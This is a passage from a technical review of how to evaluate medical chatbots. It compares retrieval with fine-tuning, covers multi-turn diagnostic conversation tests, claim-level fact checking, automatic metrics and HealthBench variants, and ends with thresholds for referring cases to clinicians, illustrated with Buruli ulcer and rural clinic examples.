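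Two of the steps can make the model seem more capable than it is. Adding the district may simply prompt the model to name the disease the district is known for. This looks like an improvement on the Buruli cases, so the developer has to check that the model doesn't start diagnosing Buruli ulcer in patients with ordinary sores. The guideline passage can also reveal the diagnosis, for example if the page is headed "Buruli ulcer". For questions about diagnosis, a page that covers several causes of skin ulcers makes a fairer test.

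### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly unaided, 70 when given the location, and 92 when given both the location and the correct passage.

Adding the location gains 8 answers and costs almost nothing, because the software can put the clinic's district and the date into every prompt. The passage gains another 22. A real search will not find every passage, so the developer has to discount that gain:

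expected score = score without passages + share of passages found × answers that the passage repairs

If the search finds the passage for 80% of the 22 questions, the expected score is 70 + 0.8 × 22 = 87.6, or about 88.

This assumes that wrong passages do no harm. If the search also failed on 20% of the 70 questions the model already answers correctly, 14 of them would come with a wrong passage. If that made two of those answers wrong, the score would fall to about 86. The developer should also measure the search's 80% success rate on the 22 questions themselves, since relevant passages may be harder to find for them than for the rest.

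Better search would not help with the 8 questions that the model gets wrong even with the passage. A stronger model might help, and its training might also have covered some of the facts that the first model needed retrieval to supply. If the stronger model scored 95 with the location alone, retrieval could add at most 5 points, which might not justify the work of building it.

Total scores don't show how many answers improved and how many got worse. A rise from 62 to 70 correct answers could mean that 8 improved and none got worse, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. It could also mean that 20 improved and 12 got worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Very small tests are even less reliable. In a pilot with 8 questions, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru saw retrieval raise a weak model's score by 25 points (two questions)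 and lower a strong model's by 12.5 (one question). The pattern disappeared when they used 200 questions.

### Separating the causes in Zanzibar

Ren varied most of these conditions separately for the Zanzibar midwifery assistant. Better instructions had helped the assistant's own model, Gemma 4 E4B, so Ren also tried them on Gemma 3n E4B, an older model of similar size, and Qwen3.5-397B, which is far too large for a tablet. The fuller instructions in the table add a consultation-like structure to the improved ones described earlier. All three models answered the 312 Kenyan questions with retrieval.

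| Model | Instructions | Key facts given | Potentially harmful answers | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Original | 13.9% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Fuller | 33.8% | 17.0% | 0 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Original | 29.7% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Fuller | 38.9% | 28.8% | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Original | 29.5% | 8.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Fuller | 55.3% | 4.2% | 0 |

The same instructions made the large model more informative and safer, but they led Gemma 3n to give more dangerous advice, such as a penicillin dose for syphilis about ten times too low. A better prompt is therefore a remedy only if the model has the knowledge needed to follow it. Language models graded the answers, and no clinician has confirmed that those rated dangerous were dangerous.

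Ren also compared models of different sizes without retrieval. The share of key facts rose from 27% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 33% for the 4-billion-parameter model on the tablet and about 47% for models with around 30 billion. Harmful answers fell from 26% to 16% and then to between 6% and 9%. Models larger than that did no better, although some were from an older generation. For this assistant, a stronger model would help more than any change to the search, but it would need a server and a connection that many clinics lack.

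These tests didn't give the models the correct passages for the same questions. Ren's test, mentioned earlier, supplied correct passages but used other questions and measured whether the answers stayed within the passages. Gemma 4 contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims in about 3% of its answers, roughly as often as the much larger Qwen, and Gemma 3n did so in 6–7%. An answer can stay within a passage and still leave out the dose, so these results don't show how many wrong answers to the Kenyan questions perfect retrieval would fix.

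### Fine-tuning against retrieval on trivia

A fair comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval starts from the same model and gives both methods the same information. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, using three 7-billion-parameter models and Wikipedia articles. Their hardest test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States in late 2023, after the models' training data ended. For one version of the fine-tuning, GPT-4 rewrote each passage in ten ways.

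| Model | Alone | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with rewritten passages | Retrieval | Retrieval and fine-tuning with rewritten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval scored much higher than fine-tuning, and adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered every score. The models learned more when they trained on more rewritten versions of a passage, so a developer who fine-tunes should state each fact in many ways. But the comparison favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the search index. The fine-tuning was also basic, because it only continued training the models to predict raw text and gave them no practice at answering questions.

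Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, corrected the second weakness. They turned Wikipedia summaries into questions and answers for fine-tuning and used the same summaries for retrieval. They tested twelve models with between 80 million and 11 billion parameters, mostly on obscure subjects. They also compared a real search with an ideal one that always returned the summary of the right page, so their results can be used to check the formula in the worked example. The real search put the right page first for 59.4% of the questions in one set of 14,000.

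| Model | Alone | Fine-tuned | Ideal search | Real search, predicted by the formula | Real search, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 1.6B | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 52.1% | 55.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 56.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The formula comes within 4 points for all three models, though it is slightly low for two of them, perhaps because other pages sometimes contain the answer too. Even with the imperfect search, retrieval added far more than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on top of retrieval helped most of the smaller models, including StableLM2, but did little for the larger ones and sometimes made them worse.

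These questions are easier to search for than a patient's symptoms because each names its subject. They also ask for a single fact, whereas a diagnosis requires weighing several findings.

### Medical comparisons

Some medical comparisons of fine-tuning and retrieval change more than the method. Agrawal, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Conversation AI Dialog for Medicare powered by Finetuning and Retrieval Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 but used GPT-4 to write the answers with retrieval. Retrieval could therefore score better just because GPT-4 is the better model.

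In *Medical LLMs*, Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning, retrieval and the two combined on the same five small models, using MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 medical questions and answers. Retrieval, with or without fine-tuning, mostly beat fine-tuning alone. But they scored answers by their similarity to reference texts. "Take the antibiotics for two weeks" is very similar to "take the antibiotics for eight weeks", but only eight weeks is right for Buruli ulcer. They also left the unadapted models out of the comparison, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning alone helped.

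*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found that fine-tuning raised accuracy more than retrieval did. It tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical exam. Gemma scored 46.4% alone and 47.3% with retrieval, while MedGemma scored 53.3% alone and 51.4% with retrieval. Only the difference between the models was statistically significant.

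Retrieval had a small net effect because it corrected 156 of Gemma's answers but made 145 correct answers wrong. Each version of the model gave almost the same answers in all three repeats, so these changes reflect the retrieved passages' strong influence on the model rather than random variation.

Buskila controlled well for model size and prompts but not for data. MedGemma was trained on Google's medical collection, while the retrieval system searched only explanations from another set of exam questions. The result can help a hospital choose between two ready-made small models. It is much less useful for deciding whether to fine-tune a model on a national guideline or to retrieve that guideline, because neither method had access to one.

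A fine-tuned model can still benefit from a system that includes retrieval. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* reports on four models with medical fine-tuning, including MedGemma 4B. Ordinary retrieval left their average at 67%, but a system that searched and reasoned in several steps raised it to 75%. MedGemma 4B went from 56% to 66%. Some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than the documents.

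The best-matched medical data come from the Mayo Clinic. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from patients recovering from surgery. Two experts used patient leaflets to write 600 questions and answers for fine-tuning, and retrieval searched the same leaflets. Three clinicians then graded the answers to 150 test questions without knowing which version had produced each answer.

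| | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recovery, correct (of 120) | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Unrelated questions, correctly declined (of 30) | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All questions | 68.0% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 97.3% |

Refusals to discuss unrelated subjects account for 30 of the 44 additional correct answers in the rise from 68% to 97%. The unmodified model had no instruction to refuse, so adding one to its prompt might have had the same effect. The data that the team used to choose its settings also contained the 30 unrelated questions and 20 emergencies word for word.

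On the questions about recovery, only the combination was significantly better than the untouched model, and the three adapted versions did not differ significantly from one another. Gemini already answered 85% of these questions correctly, so there was little room for improvement. This fits the earlier finding that retrieval helps most with facts a model has not seen, since surgical leaflets are common online while a district's referral rules may not be.

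### RareSeek-R1 combines the two

Developers who combine the methods usually fine-tune a model to improve its reasoning in a specialty and add retrieval to supply current facts (Collaco, Srinivasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare AI Systems*). RareSeek-R1 applies this idea to rare diseases (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*). Its base is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

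In the first training stage, the model learned from 149,341 texts: 48,852 Chinese hospital records, 35,722 reference texts and guidelines, 30,101 published case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. In the next stage, it learned to write out its reasoning from 17,477 worked diagnoses. Clinicians wrote 500 of these. DeepSeek-R1 generated the rest, GPT-4o screened them, and experts reviewed the doubtful ones.

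Yang and colleagues put several models through the same stages. The first stage raised accuracy by an average of 11.8% on records from the training hospitals and 4.4% on RareBench, which contains only lists of findings. The reasoning stage added another 9.5% and 3.9%, respectively. Both gains were therefore larger on the kind of record the models had trained on.

Retrieval comes last and uses a knowledge graph that links diseases, findings, genes and 635,439 genetic variants. The software converts each item in the patient's record to a standard code and looks up that code's links in the graph. Exact lookup suits genetic data because a similarity search could confuse two variants whose names differ by one character. If the findings match many diseases, the software ranks the matches by information content, which gives uncommon findings more weight.

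Yang and colleagues measured what the graph added to the fine-tuned model. The table gives Recall@1.

| Input | Without graph | With graph | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **147 hospital patients** | | | |
| Medical record | 31.2% | 33.2% | 2.0 |
| Genetic variants | 47.7% | 55.7% | 8.0 |
| Both | 57.5% | 77.0% | 19.5 |
| **5,213 published cases** | | | |
| Findings | 21.0% | 41.4% | 20.4 |
| Genetic variants | 47.9% | 61.5% | 13.6 |
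| Both | 55.0% | 73.4% | 18.4 |

For the hospital patients, the graph made almost no difference until the input included genetic variants. A model is unlikely to have memorized the effects of hundreds of thousands of variants, so a lookup should help most there. In a separate set of 110 hospital records covering 12 neurological and metabolic diseases, the graph raised accuracy from 47.3% to 58.2%, so it may help with some diseases even without a list of variants.

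The measured gains on published cases are probably too high, because these cases come from Phenopacket Store, which shares many sources with the databases used to build the graph.

Without the graph, RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of 4,306 records from the training hospitals, but in 31.2% of the 147 records in the table. The larger set covers 75 diseases, while the smaller one covers 109. Fine-tuning seems to have worked best for diseases with many local records, which leaves retrieval more room to improve results for the others.

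Yang and colleagues tested the graph only with the fine-tuned model, so the model might have gained as much from it without fine-tuning. A hospital that wanted to know whether it needed both methods would have to test all four combinations, as the Mayo Clinic team did.

### Practical costs

When retrieval and fine-tuning are similarly accurate, the choice may depend on how often the guidelines change. With retrieval, someone replaces the document and rebuilds that part of the index. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* points out that a hospital could replace the English guidelines in the system's index with its own. With fine-tuning, the developer has to find every training example that the new guideline contradicts, correct it and train again. Training can be quick, and each run at the Mayo Clinic took 30 to 45 minutes on rented computers. Testing the new version takes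 longer, but the developer can't skip it because fine-tuning can introduce dangerous errors, as Ajibade and colleagues found with HelpMum's vaccination model.

Both methods can work without the internet. On the Zanzibar tablet, the language model takes up 3.66 gigabytes and the searchable guidelines about 0.28. The search adds less than two seconds, but a complete answer took a median of 43 seconds on the tablet's main processor and 19 seconds on its graphics chip. Ren measured these times with the original instructions, which produced shorter answers, on an expensive tablet with 16 gigabytes of memory. A cheaper device would be slower. Working offline also removes some of retrieval's advantage in updating, since each new guideline has to be copied to every tablet.

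The risk to patient privacy depends mostly on what the developer puts into the system. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) covers a Slovenian chatbot that searches national guidelines and a system that searches medical records. The guidelines contain nothing private, but patients' questions may, which is a risk if they are sent to an outside server. Records need much stricter control. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) uses the same 144,000 patient messages for fine-tuning and retrieval. The retrieval version adds the five most similar messages to the prompt, along with the clinicians' replies and summaries of those patients' records, so one patient's details could appear in a draft to another.

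Fine-tuning on such messages carries a similar risk, because models can repeat private information from their training data. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, cites research on this problem. If a patient withdraws consent, a hospital can delete the message from a search index, but removing it from a model's weights would normally require retraining the model without it.

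Retrieval also makes it easier to trace a statement to its source. A midwife using the Zanzibar assistant can check a dose of magnesium sulfate on the guideline page the assistant cites. A fine-tuned model can also produce citations, but it may invent them. In the English guideline study, the medical model Meditron3-8B scored 43% for faithfulness without retrieval, while a general model with retrieval scored 99.5%. Some of that difference arises because the measure is based on agreement with a text that Meditron never received.

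*Clinicians' time* is probably the scarcest resource. Fine-tuning requires them to write or check hundreds or thousands of examples, while retrieval requires them to choose documents, settle contradictions and check the dose tables. They also have to grade the tests in this section. A hundred questions, each asked three times under each of five conditions (unaided, with location, with passage, reworded and translated), produce 1,500 answers. Grading these at a minute each takes 25 hours, far less than the 600 hours estimated earlier for checking a large training set. Clinicians can skip that checking if the tests show that the model needed only the name of the district.

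## Checking facts across a whole conversation

The tests described so far mostly give a model a complete question and grade one answer. But a patient may offer two details and wait to be asked for more. In a conversation, the chatbot also has to ask for the facts that decide the diagnosis, revise its view as it learns them, and avoid contradicting itself.

### Asking for the telling fact

A man with a fever may not think to mention that he flew in from Angola last week. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models diagnose cases when they have to ask for such details. The study turned 1,387 published diagnostic cases into structured records. Fifteen models first diagnosed each case from the complete record, then started again with only a brief chart note and questioned a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. The table shows results for five of the models.

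| Model | Correct with the full record | Correct after a conversation | Share of recorded facts the model drew out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 72% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 32% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 25% | 30% |
| HuatuoGPT (medical) | 61% | 36% | 37% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 20% | 24% |

All fifteen models lost between 13 and 39 percentage points of accuracy. Drawing out more facts did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained three times as many facts as GPT-4o but was right less often. Longer conversations didn't help much either, and accuracy usually levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the cases come from public exam sets and journals, and a model could recognise a familiar case more easily from its full record.

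The team read 943 of the failed conversations. In 30% of them, the model never asked about details that reviewers considered decisive, such as exposures for an infection or family history for an inherited disease. In 40%, it had enough evidence but hedged or recommended general tests without committing to a diagnosis. The patient's way of speaking also affected accuracy, which was 7 to 8 points lower for simulated patients with the least education than for those with the most, even though the medical facts were the same.

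Three resident doctors questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They were right 48% of the time, compared with an average of 27% for five of the models, and needed fewer questions. The team rated difficulty partly by how much language models disagreed about a case. If it used those ratings to choose the 60 cases, that favoured the doctors. The five models also did not include Kimi K2.5, the best of the fifteen.

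### Changing a diagnosis for the right reason

Early in a conversation, the system should keep a list of several possible diseases, which doctors call the differential diagnosis. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on this task, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, using 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each vignette in stages, and at each stage they had to select every correct option from a list of possible diagnoses, tests or treatments.

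All 21 models failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis and less than 40% of those on the final diagnosis, according to HealthDay (2026). But an answer counted as a failure unless it was completely right. If a question had 15 options and a model classified each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail 79% of such questions. The models' average accuracy, which seems to give partial credit, was about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That gap is still large, and it resembles the one between the screening and confirmation cases in RareArena.

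Rao and colleagues switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web search, so the newest models could probably do better. The vignettes also supplied each new fact unprompted, so the study tests how models use facts as they arrive but not whether they prompt for them.

A system can also change its answer too readily. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots that support ear health in South Africa, diabetes care in Kenya and lung rehabilitation in India. Simulated users held conversations of up to ten turns with versions built on MedGemma and on ChatGPT or Claude. Local staff checked beforehand that the simulated users' languages, wording and circumstances matched those of real users.

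A simulated user who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the Kenyan chatbot correctly treated this as an emergency. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, it told her this could be normal. In the first round, the chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only 2 of the 9 scenarios in which a user played down the symptoms. The users had offered reassurance and excuses, but no new medical information that justified changing the advice. A test that ended after the chatbot's first reply would have missed these failures.

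### Scripting and scoring the conversations

A developer can build a conversation test from the same cases as the single-question tests. For the Ghanaian district with Buruli ulcer, the procedure could look like this:

1. Choose patients with confirmed diagnoses in three groups: common conditions such as ordinary infected sores, rare diseases, and endemic ones such as Buruli ulcer.
2. Write a fact sheet for each patient, without the diagnosis. A local clinician marks the telling facts, such as where the child lives and that the lump was painless.
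3. Decide what the patient volunteers and what the chatbot has to ask for.
4. Run each conversation several times, with the original model and with the adapted one. In some runs, the patient gives vague answers or plays the symptoms down.
5. Split the chatbot's replies into separate claims and check each one against a dated source.
6. Compare the claims with one another and count the contradictions.

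A language model can play the patient, but it needs strict rules so that it doesn't invent symptoms. The instructions in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) limit the patient's opening message to two facts and require every later medical statement to come from the fact sheet. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), the simulated source answers "Not sure" to any question that doesn't match an item on its list. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) use a stricter method in *MTDiag*. They write the patient's possible sentences in advance and let the language model only choose among them. Which language model plays the patient may matter less than these rules. When Mohamed and colleagues tried three patient models with GPT-4o as the doctor, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by no more than 2 points.

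A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false. "Buruli ulcer needs two antibiotics for eight weeks" contains two claims, one about the number of drugs and one about the duration. The source used to check a claim needs a date because guidance changes, as it did when tablets replaced injections for Buruli ulcer.

A chatbot that changes its answer because of a new fact is revising its view, not contradicting itself. Suppose it first says that an ordinary infection is most likely, then switches to Buruli ulcer after the mother mentions that the lump was painless. That change is a revision. In the earlier example, however, nothing the mother had said could explain why the chatbot changed its advice on whether the disease spreads by touch. Reviewers should therefore note which new fact, if any, came between two conflicting statements.

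Checking 2,400 claims, 40 from each of 60 conversations, would take 40 hours at a minute per claim. A language model can split the replies into claims and mark each one as supported, contradicted or uncheckable. Clinicians can then check all the contradicted and uncheckable claims and a sample of the supported ones.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the mother of the child with Buruli ulcer talks to two versions of a chatbot. Each makes 40 claims.

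| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 34 | 34 |
| Contradicted by the source | 4 | 4 |
| Uncheckable | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous errors among the contradicted claims | 0 | 1 |
| Pairs of claims that contradict each other | 0 | 1 |
| Telling facts the chatbot asked for | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The share of checkable claims that are correct is the same for both versions:

supported ÷ (supported + contradicted) = 34 ÷ 38 = 89%

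Version A's four errors are trivial, such as the wrong year for a change in treatment guidelines, but one of version B's errors is the dangerous claim that two weeks of antibiotics will cure the ulcer. Both versions score 89% because every error counts the same. Adding 40 true but obvious statements about washing hands and eating well would raise version B's score to 95% (74 of 78) without removing the dangerous claim.

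Evaluators should therefore report dangerous errors separately, as the share of conversations that contain at least one. Finding none in 60 conversations would still be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Evaluators should also report the number of uncheckable claims, since a chatbot could raise its score by being too vague to check.

Counting claims misses harm from what the chatbot leaves out. Chouayfati and colleagues give the example of a patient with a three-week headache caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness without prompt treatment. One simulated examiner asks about scalp tenderness, pain on chewing and changes in vision, and finds the disease. Another asks only about stress, screen time, fluids and family history. It wrongly diagnoses a tension headache, though everything it says about tension headaches could be true.

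Their scheme has three classes of harm: treatment unsafe for the patient's actual disease, delayed care for an emergency, and failure to give advice the case required. To apply it, the clinician who writes the fact sheet must also list what the chatbot has to say before the conversation ends. They also propose a measure of premature closure, which flags a diagnosis made before the system has asked about enough of the disease's expected symptoms.

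### Word overlap and LLM judges

Developers often try to avoid this work with automatic scores. One of the best known is BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer:

BLEU = length penalty × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, p<sub>2</sub> is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. Against the reference "take the antibiotics for eight weeks", the dangerous answer from the earlier example, "take the antibiotics for two weeks", scores 0.54 out of 1. The correct answer "he needs eight weeks of treatment" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

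Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with an LLM judge in *When Metrics Disagree*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 5,000 doctor-patient exchanges that ChatGPT had written. They then calculated word overlap for 84 exchanges and had GPT-4 grade the answers to 20 questions.

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.0033 | 0.0216 |
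| ROUGE-1, overlap of single words (0 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4's grade for accuracy (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4's grade for helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.15 |

BLEU rose by 549%, but it started near zero and remained very low. The fine-tuned model had probably learned the phrasing of ChatGPT's invented doctors, and the reference answers seem to share that style. GPT-4 graded the original model slightly higher on all four of its measures. None of those differences was statistically significant, and with only 20 questions the test could have missed a real difference in either direction. The two methods gave conflicting results on whether fine-tuning helped, and no clinician graded the answers.

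Sun and colleagues also report that the model struggled with less common conditions, which were scarce in its training data. They give no figures for this, and the averages in the table would not show it.

### Steady answers that are wrong

Another shortcut is to ask the same question in several ways and trust the answer if it stays the same. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tried this with five models that run on an ordinary computer. Each answered 600 medical questions in five phrasings: the original wording, formal language, plain language, a bare version, and one that told the model to act as a physician. The consistency score for a question is:

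consistency = phrasings that produced the most common answer ÷ 5

If a model answers A, B, B, B and A, its consistency is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Random guessing among four options would average about 0.5, so only a score well above that is good evidence of consistency.

On 200 questions in the style of the US medical exam, Google's Gemma 2 2B had the highest average consistency (0.89) but only 40% accuracy. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was less consistent (0.78) but more accurate (49%). Gemma gave the same answer to all five phrasings of 127 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. A model that lacks a fact can make the same mistake every time, so a chatbot may be wrong throughout a conversation without contradicting itself. The procedure therefore also checks each claim against a source.

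The physician role lowered Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on the exam questions from 48% with the bare version to 26.5%. Hariprasad concludes that developers should avoid such instructions, but Llama 3.2 did best on questions about research abstracts when told to act as a physician. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and Xia's test of rewritten hospital cases suggests that phrasing matters much less for the strongest current models, though small offline models like those in Hariprasad's test still need checking.

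### HealthBench and its versions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test built on health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) describes its 5,000 conversations, most of which a language model generated from situations that doctors had listed. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. A language model then checks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote for that case. Good content earns points and harmful content loses them:

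score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

For example, the criteria for a reply to the Buruli patient's mother might give 10 points for telling her to have the ulcer tested, 6 for asking where the family lives and 4 for explaining how to dress the wound. They might deduct 8 for saying that two weeks of antibiotics are enough. A reply that recommends testing, explains the dressing and gives the wrong duration would score (10 + 4 − 8) ÷ 20, or 30%.

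One version, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which several doctors agreed were critical. Each conversation is graded on only a few of them, and none deducts points. If the only criterion for the mother's conversation were whether the reply recommended medical care, the same reply would score 100%.

This explains how Mandarapu and Kunkunuru could measure 90.9 for GPT-5.2 on Consensus and 46.5 on the full set. A HealthBench score therefore means little unless the version is given. The high score for GPT in the earlier comparison with OpenEvidence and UpToDate also came from Consensus. The ideal answers supplied with HealthBench scored only about 47 on the full set and about 82 on Consensus, so GPT-5.2's low score does not mean that more than half of its advice was wrong. Unusually harsh grading probably didn't cause the low score, since the graders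 agreed with doctors' judgements 82.5% of the time, about as often as HealthBench's original grader.

The criteria also reflect the countries they were written for. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japan with the help of Japanese doctors. In one, a user has chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advises calling 119, Japan's ambulance number. The reply scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the Japanese ones. Across 18 models, the average score rose by less than 3 points and the ranking changed little, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem. Some criteria could even reward harmful advice. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found one that favoured recommending a strong prescription steroid for unsupervised use, which is dangerous in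 Japan.

Even with local criteria, HealthBench grades only one reply. The earlier messages are fixed, so the test cannot show whether the model would have asked about travel or contradicted itself later.

### Rare and regional cases, before and after adaptation

No published test appears to compare the same model before and after local adaptation across whole conversations about rare or endemic diseases. The doctors who graded HelpMum's models made this comparison, but only on single questions. Several other studies fill part of this gap.

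Hisada and colleagues compared general models with versions trained further on Japanese text. Swallow 8B met 17 percentage points more of the Japan-specific criteria than Qwen3 8B, the model it came from. For the 32-billion-parameter versions, the gain was only 6 to 8 points. A larger model with extra training on Japanese medical material gained about 1 point, which could be due to chance. These results are good evidence that training on a country's language can improve a small model's local advice, but the study tested single replies, mostly to general health questions.

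Mittal and colleagues did test whole conversations before and after changes, but they changed the chatbots' instructions and surrounding software, not the models' medical knowledge. After four rounds, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in every scenario where the user played down symptoms. Some of the early failures came from the software, which in one case ended the session when a new mother with a dangerous blood pressure problem sent a polite acknowledgement. The transcript alone would not have shown whether the model or the software was at fault.

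The final scores may overstate the improvement. The team added scenarios between rounds, so the rounds are not directly comparable. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the users and graded the conversations, and the lead authors' company sells this kind of testing. One of the improved replies was still unsafe. When a mother described signs of meningitis in her child, the South African chatbot refused to agree that she could wait until morning, but the most urgent advice it gave was to go to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

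For rare diseases, *HPOQuest* (2026) describes a system that chooses which finding to ask about next based on the diseases still under consideration. Most earlier rare-disease systems are designed to start with the full list of findings. However, the patient's answers in *HPOQuest* come from coded records, so they lack the vagueness of real speech. *Fine-Tuning DialoGPT on Common Diseases in Rural Nepal for Medical Conversations* (2025) covers regional care. Health professionals judged 100 samples of the model's dialogue to be medically reasonable, but without the same grades for the original model, the result doesn't show what fine-tuning added.

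Chouayfati and colleagues provide the most useful material for a proper comparison. Their collection includes 415 cases from published reports of rare or unusual illness, as well as common emergencies. They have not yet published results for any model. The reports are freely available online, so models may have been trained on them. A team in Ghana could use these cases to test for rare diseases, but it would still have to write its own Buruli cases with local clinicians.

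## Deciding when the system should hand over to a clinician

After asking its questions and reaching a diagnosis, a chatbot has to decide whether to endorse the diagnosis or refer the case to a clinician. It needs to refer some cases so that patients aren't left with all its mistakes, but it would be useless if it referred every one.

### Confident errors and needless referrals

A confident error can delay treatment or lead to pointless tests. A needless referral can cost a family a day's wages and take an appointment from a sicker patient. Suppose the system's diagnosis has a probability *q* of being right, an error does harm *E*, and a needless referral does harm *N*. Answering is better than referring when

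(1 − *q*) × *E* < *q* × *N*, or equivalently *q* > *E* ÷ (*E* + *N*)

If an error is nine times as harmful as a needless referral, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If the nearest hospital is two days away, an error might be only three times as harmful as a needless referral, and 75% would be enough.

In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) ran three models on the 200 Nigerian fever cases described earlier. The table counts each model's errors by type, calculated from the published rates, and adds a rule that needs no model.

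| | Referred too late or not at all | Referred needlessly or too urgently |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 106 | 2 |
| Send everyone to hospital at once | 0 | 100 |

If a late or missed referral is considered as bad as a needless one, Llama 3.3 does best. If it is considered about 1.6 to 7.5 times as bad, Claude does best. Above that, sending everyone to hospital beats all three models. However, half of these invented patients are emergencies, so sending everyone to hospital would produce far more needless referrals in an ordinary clinic.

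Gabriel and Olawuyi also conclude that the best model depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted, but their ranking is unreliable. They rank Llama 3.3 slightly ahead of Claude in their "balanced" setting, whereas Claude comes out ahead when the scores are calculated from their published weights and error rates.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. Making such a system more cautious would reduce the first figure but probably raise the second. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to escalate more cases needlessly.

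Most models in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) were more likely than physicians to escalate needlessly. But in *Dental-TriageBench* (2026), models missed needed referrals more often than dentists did, so a developer can't assume a model will be too cautious.

### A limit that confidence cannot raise

A system that defers needs some measure of confidence to choose which cases to answer. Jiang and colleagues first ask whether even a perfect measure would be good enough. Suppose a system's first diagnosis is right for a share *p* of *N* patients, and the system answers a share *c* of them. It has *pN* correct diagnoses in total and gives *cN* answers, so the number of correct answers cannot exceed either figure:

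correct answers ≤ the smaller of *cN* and *pN*

Dividing by the number of answers gives

accuracy on answered cases ≤ the smaller of 1 and *p*/*c*

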